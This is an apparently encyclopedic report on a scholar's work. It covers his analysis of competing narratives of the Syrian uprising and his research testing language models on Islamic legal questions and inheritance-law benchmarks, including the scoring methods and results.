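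Al-Khatib wrote about his own country in *Syrian revolution and the conflict over narratives*. SyriaUntold published the article on 19 March 2021, in a series for the tenth anniversary of the uprising. Pascale Menassa translated it from Arabic into English.

He argues that from the beginning Syrians were also fighting over who could describe events in their country. Under Hafez al-Assad, who ruled from 1971 to 2000, people could express only the government's account. Little changed under his son Bashar, apart from an opening known as the Damascus Spring, from July 2000 to February 2001. The state banned political activity and even talk about politics. Al-Khatib calls narration a political act because Syrians who publicly described their lives were breaking a rule on which the government depended.

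His main evidence comes from the political scientist Wendy Pearlman, who studied the accounts of about 200 Syrian refugees and found a common story about fear. Fear had kept people obedient before 2011, and the protests helped them overcome it. As the conflict went on, fear became an almost normal part of life, mixed with vague worries about the future. Al-Khatib also draws on another political scientist, Lisa Wedeen, for the idea that Syrians make speech less political when they repeat official rhetoric and more political when they tell their own stories. Pearlman's evidence is limited because people who fled the country may have experienced the uprising differently from those who stayed.

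Opposition organisations also told stories for strategic reasons. Al-Khatib cites Rhys Crilley's study of the opposition National Coalition's English-language Facebook page. Crilley analysed 1,174 posts and 528 sets of images from November 2012 to March 2015, and found that the coalition used pictures of suffering to seek support abroad. Al-Khatib considers such pictures politically significant because they showed the dead and displaced as people rather than numbers.

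Al-Khatib sorts accounts of the uprising into three "grand narratives", each with smaller ones that branch off from it or support it. He attributes the first, which opposes the revolution, to three groups. Some people had religious objections, such as the scholar Muhammad Said Ramadan al-Bouti, who saw revolt as disobedience to the ruler and a cause of strife. In the terms of the 2014 article, he would be a jurist of the state. Modernists such as the poet Adonis and the writer Georges Tarabichi thought that society had to change before it could have a revolution, and distrusted one that came out of the mosques. The third group expected to lose their privileges if the government fell. Al-Khatib includes businessmen, the children of officials and most Alawites, the religious minority to which the Assad family belongs.

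The government adapted its story to its audience. It told minorities that it was protecting them from a Sunni revolt, secular people that it was defending them against jihadists, and opponents of Israel and the West that the protesters were part of a foreign conspiracy. Russia and Iran repeated the claim that the rebels were terrorists. Iranian leaders preferred to call them "takfiris", meaning Muslims who declare other Muslims to be unbelievers. This term also marked the rebels as Sunni.

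Al-Khatib argues that the government made the conflict sectarian to win over minorities and foreign governments. The presidential adviser Bouthaina Shaaban spoke publicly of a sectarian dimension as early as March 2011. Government supporters spread a slogan that threatened Christians with exile and Alawites with death, although al-Khatib acknowledges that nobody knows who invented it.

The second grand narrative is the protesters' own. In their account, a peaceful and inclusive movement asked for reform, called for the government's fall only after the government responded with violence, and took up arms to defend itself. Al-Khatib finds this narrative in the protesters' actions and chants. When the government announced more public spending after protests in Daraa, for example, people there replied that they were not hungry and wanted freedom.

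Researchers produced the third, which he calls analytical. Some attributed the uprising to economic liberalisation, which had hurt the poor, and others to old sectarian conflicts. Jamal Barout combined economic and social causes and called the uprising a "revolution of local societies", meaning smaller cities and the poorer districts of large ones.

SyriaUntold's editors used the term "grand narrative" more strictly than al-Khatib, who uses it for any central account that smaller ones support. In their introduction to the series, *On narratives of the Syrian revolution* (2021), they defined it as a general vision of history, including its meaning and value, and concluded that no Syrian narrative had yet become one. Their count can therefore differ from al-Khatib's even if they agree about Syria. Hazem Nahar, who wrote the other main classification in the series, was also doubtful about a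 shared account, and in *Our narratives about the Syrian explosion* he called agreement on a general and objective narrative "akin to a dream".

Al-Khatib considers his classification useful because it separates participants in events from observers. He also uses it to criticise some of the observers. In his view, researchers who attributed hidden motives to the protesters, instead of listening to their reasons, repeated the mistake of a government that had silenced Syrians for decades. He recommends that researchers rely on interviews and on the protesters' slogans and symbols. He sympathises with the uprising, which he calls an "unprecedented act of liberation that was buried with brutality". He wrote this before the government that had crushed the uprising fell in December 2024.

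The advice is sound as a starting point, but al-Khatib does not apply it to both sides. He uses the protesters' own chants to explain their motives, but he attributes many government supporters' loyalty to the privileges they wanted to keep. He also writes that the government understood itself "only through its sectarian identity", a kind of claim about inner motives that he tells researchers to avoid. By his own standard, a study of the uprising would also need interviews with Alawites and businessmen who supported Assad, some of whom might well have spoken of fear too.

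## Work on artificial intelligence and religious guidance

Since 2024, al-Khatib has studied whether artificial intelligence (AI) can help answer religious questions. He gave his own view in a talk that year. His other work in the field consists of papers with six to twelve authors, so the findings may not reflect his own opinions.

These systems are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions by generating words. They can write false statements as fluently as true ones, an error researchers call hallucination.

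### The "AI Mufti" talk

On 25 September 2024, al-Khatib spoke on "AI Mufti and the Value of Trust" at an online winter school run by CILE and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. He does not appear to have published the talk or any later statement on the subject, so this report relies on the organisers' summary, CILE (2024), for his view.

Al-Khatib accepted that AI could make fatwas quicker to produce and easier to obtain. He warned that people could lose personal contact with a mufti, that nobody might be able to see how the system reached its decision, that its data might be biased, and that muftis' moral responsibility for their answers might weaken. He concluded that AI can help spread religious rulings but should not replace the judgement of a trained mufti, who takes a person's circumstances into account.

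For example, someone might ask whether they may take a loan that charges interest. A mufti can ask why they need the money and whether they have another way to get it. A program that answers only the typed question lacks this information. If it was trained mostly on the texts of one school of law, it may also leave out what the other schools allow, and the person asking would have no way of knowing.

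Al-Khatib proposed four safeguards: human oversight, transparent algorithms, measures against biased data, and keeping the human elements of giving a fatwa. It is unclear from CILE's summary how much oversight he wanted. AI saves less time if a mufti checks every answer, but if muftis check only a sample, some people will act on rulings that no scholar has seen.

His colleague Samer Rashwani, who spoke at the same event, wanted to limit AI to collecting data and checking facts. Participants asked al-Khatib how AI could preserve the diversity of Islamic legal sources, a problem that later appeared in the tests he co-authored.

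### Two funded projects

Al-Khatib's larger AI project aims to build IslamGPT 1.0, a language model for Arabic sources in Islamic studies. Mohammed Ghaly, CILE's director, leads the project, which began in April 2024, and al-Khatib is one of several principal investigators. According to CILE's *Transforming Islamic Studies in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), Qatar Research, Development and Innovation funds the project, and its partners are Qatar University and the University of Bradford.

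The team promised to train the model on billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from classical and modern Arabic works. It also planned to label every paragraph with details such as its author, discipline and historical context. The model would base its answers on these labelled documents to reduce hallucinations. This resembles retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up passages in a chosen collection and uses them to answer.

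The team does not appear to have released IslamGPT. Its members have published tests of how other organisations' models handle inheritance law, along with data and code. These tests seem to be part of the project, because most of the same people worked on them and the code for the latest one is in an online account called "islamgpt1".

The other project, which began in July 2025, applies Islamic media ethics to misinformation. Rashid Yahiaoui leads it, and HBKU lists al-Khatib as a co-lead principal investigator, a more senior role than he has in IslamGPT. In HBKU's *Islamic Media Ethics in the Digital Age*, the team promised a public digital literacy campaign and an AI fact-checking system trained on authentic Islamic sources. The project's website, Islamic Media Ethics, lists two papers, one testing retrieval and the other surveying research on AI and Islamic knowledge, but it doesn't list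 the campaign or the fact-checking system.

### Inheritance law as a test

Islamic inheritance law makes a useful test because its rules are strict and most cases have a definite numerical answer. A jurist first works out which surviving relatives inherit. Closer relatives can exclude more distant ones, which is called blocking (*hajb*). For example, a son blocks the dead person's brothers. Some heirs then receive fixed fractions of the estate, and others, called residuary heirs, take what is left.

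The fixed fractions sometimes add up to more than the whole estate. The jurist then reduces them all in proportion, an adjustment called *'awl*. Suppose a man leaves a father, a mother, a wife and four daughters, and an estate of 27,000 riyals:

| Heir | Fixed share | In 24ths | Share after *'awl* | Amount (riyals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 1/6 | 4 | 4/27 | 4,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4 | 4/27 | 4,000 |
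| Wife | 1/8 | 3 | 3/27 | 3,000 |
| Four daughters together | 2/3 | 16 | 16/27 | 16,000 |
| Total | 27/24 | 27 | 27/27 | 27,000 |

The shares add up to 27/24, so the jurist divides the estate into 27 parts instead of 24, and the wife receives a ninth instead of an eighth.

The opposite adjustment, *radd*, applies when the fixed shares leave a surplus and no residuary heir can take it. If a mother receives 1/6 and a daughter 1/2, a third of the estate remains. Mother and daughter divide this in proportion to their shares, so the mother ends up with 1/4 of the estate and the daughter with 3/4.

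In *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani et al., 2025), al-Khatib and five co-authors tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about such cases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned fatwas from the website IslamWeb into questions with six possible answers, and four experts in Islamic studies reviewed the questions.

OpenAI's o3 did best, with 93.4% correct, followed by Gemini 2.5 with 90.6%. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model without o3's step-by-step reasoning, scored 74.0%. The other four models scored below 50%, and ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic, came last with 42.9%. On the harder half of the questions, ALLaM scored 27.8%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. ALLaM is much smaller than some of the other models, so its result does not mean that specialising in Arabic is useless.

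Some models invented religious evidence. Meta's LLaMA supported a wrong answer with a verse of the Quran that does not exist, and in another case it cited a non-existent hadith. Other mistakes were in simple arithmetic. ALLaM correctly gave a wife an eighth of 24,000 but calculated this as 6,000 instead of 3,000.

A model could also give a correct answer with faulty reasoning. Bouchekif and colleagues examined the explanations in 40 cases where models had chosen the right answer, and found basic errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's explanations, 32.5% of Fanar's (another Arabic model) and 47% of LLaMA's. Such errors matter even when the family divides the estate correctly, because someone who trusts the answer may repeat a false verse or hadith.

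Even the stronger models had trouble with differences between jurists, an issue that participants in al-Khatib's talk had raised. When asked for the Maliki school's position on an intersex heir, Gemini justified its answer with Shafi'i law. In disputed cases, all the models tended to give the majority opinion without mentioning valid minority views.

The 1,000 questions were part of QIAS 2025, a competition in which research groups tested their systems on the same material. Al-Khatib co-authored the overview of its results. According to CILE's *QIAS 2025 Shared Task*, the competition had a separate test of general Islamic knowledge, including hadith, jurisprudence and commentary on the Quran.

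### MAWARITH and its scoring

Al-Khatib was one of eight co-authors on *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), which presents a dataset of 12,500 inheritance cases in Arabic, 12,000 for training and 500 for testing. Models had to work out the full division of each estate, because multiple-choice questions cannot show whether a model could solve a case without seeing the possible answers. An online inheritance calculator supplied the correct shares, and experts added explanations.

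The score for each case, called MIR-E, has four parts:

MIR-E = 0.3H + 0.3S + 0.1A + 0.3F

H measures whether the model found the right heirs and the right number of each. S is the proportion of heirs whose initial share is correct, and F is the proportion whose final share is correct. A measures whether the model correctly identified that the case needed *'awl*, *radd* or neither, and it counts only if H and S are both perfect. A model can therefore earn points for correct early steps even if it makes a mistake later.

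Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 on the test cases. The best of the five open models, which others can download and run, was Qwen3-32B, with 0.437. LLaMA sometimes gave inheritance shares to brothers and uncles even though the dead person had a son. The researchers also gave the models a separate list of the relatives, so difficult Arabic does not fully explain such mistakes.

Gemini found exactly the right heirs in about 78% of the 500 cases, and got the heirs, initial shares and adjustment all right in 372. Its MIR-E score of about 90% is not the share of cases it solved, because an answer with one wrong heir can still score high, even though it may be useless to a family.

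The scoring is also lenient about numbers. It accepts any initial share within 0.1 of the correct one, a margin equal to a tenth of the whole estate. A sixth and an eighth differ by only 0.042, so in the case above a model could swap the mother's and wife's shares without losing points. It could also confuse a quarter with a sixth or a third without penalty. It would lose points for giving the wife a quarter instead of an eighth, because that error is 0.125.

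If the same scale applies to final shares, a model could ignore *'awl* and still score 0.9 on the case, even though its shares would add up to 112.5% of the estate. It would give the daughters 0.667 of the estate instead of 0.593, but that error and the errors for the other heirs are within the tolerance.

However, the dataset stores each person's final share as a percentage. If the scoring program compares those percentages directly, 0.1 means a tenth of a percentage point, and the same answer would score 0.6. Bouchekif and colleagues do not specify which scale they used for this part. The difference has little effect on the overall results. Only 39 of the test cases involve *'awl* and five involve *radd*, so an otherwise perfect model could apply neither and still average more than 0.96.

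The loose tolerance can only raise scores, so the best model's success is less certain than the weak models' failure.

Open models soon did much better with help. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, which used the MAWARITH cases and attracted 16 teams. Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues (2026), in *CVPD at QIAS 2026*, describe the winning entry, which scored 0.935 with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used a conventional calculator to create about 100,000 solved cases, and the model looked up similar ones before answering. Without help, the same model had scored 0.347 on a separate set of practice cases.

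The runner-up, which scored 0.931, used a language model only to find the heirs in the text and a program with fixed rules to apply the law and do the arithmetic. Another team scored 0.907 with an even smaller open model trained on fatwas and inheritance cases. These results suggest that a small model can do well with the help of ordinary software or specialised training.

A team that used GPT-5.4 Thinking with instructions alone scored 0.84, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash in the earlier study. The score may therefore depend on the instructions and answer format as well as the model's ability. Companies have since released newer models, so these figures may understate what AI can do now.

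Al-Khatib's role in the second competition is less clear than his role in the first. The QIAS (2025) website lists him as an organiser, and he is an author of the overview that the team posted in June 2026. But he is not listed as an author of the version in the workshop proceedings, according to the author page *Heba Sbahi*.

Inheritance tests cover only a small part of a mufti's work, and a calculator can already solve most of these cases once someone enters the heirs. The competition accepted only the majority opinion, and its organisers acknowledged that the score does not fully measure whether an explanation is clear or useful to real users. A high score is therefore compatible with al-Khatib's view that AI should not replace a mufti.

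### Retrieval and the wider field

Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) tested models on a wider range of subjects in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. Al-Khatib was one of eleven authors and the only one from the College of Islamic Studies. The team prepared 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short correct answer. About a quarter concerned inheritance, and others dealt with jurisprudence, the Prophet's life, belief and the Quran. Another language model marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so declining to answer did not count as making something up.

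Most models scored below 30% without help. The researchers then let them search the Quran, divided into its 6,236 verses. In ordinary RAG, a system retrieves passages once and the model answers from them. In the "agentic" version, the model can search repeatedly, read particular verses and revise its answer. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 21.85% to 38.85% with ordinary RAG and to 48.90% with the agentic version. The best result was 57.30%, from a larger version of Fanar, which some of the researchers had helped develop.

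Retrieval addresses part of al-Khatib's concern about opaque decisions. If a model cites a verse, a reader can check whether the verse exists and what it says. But the reader still has to judge whether the answer follows from the verse, which may require legal training. Many rulings depend on hadith and jurists' reasoning, so a collection of Quranic verses cannot support every answer.

Bhatia and colleagues chose questions with a single answer because these are easier to mark reliably. They left disputed questions, which are another part of a mufti's work, for later research. Even the best system failed to answer more than 40% of the questions correctly, although, in having a single answer, they were simpler than many that people ask a mufti.

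The same project produced *Advances in AI Systems on Islamic Knowledge Capabilities*, in which Bhatia, Mubarak, al-Khatib and nine co-authors surveyed 160 papers. They argued that AI systems should show their sources, acknowledge legitimate disagreement between jurists, and decline to answer when a question lacks necessary details. They counted 20 papers on jurisprudence and fatwas, only five of which focused on the schools of law and their disagreements.
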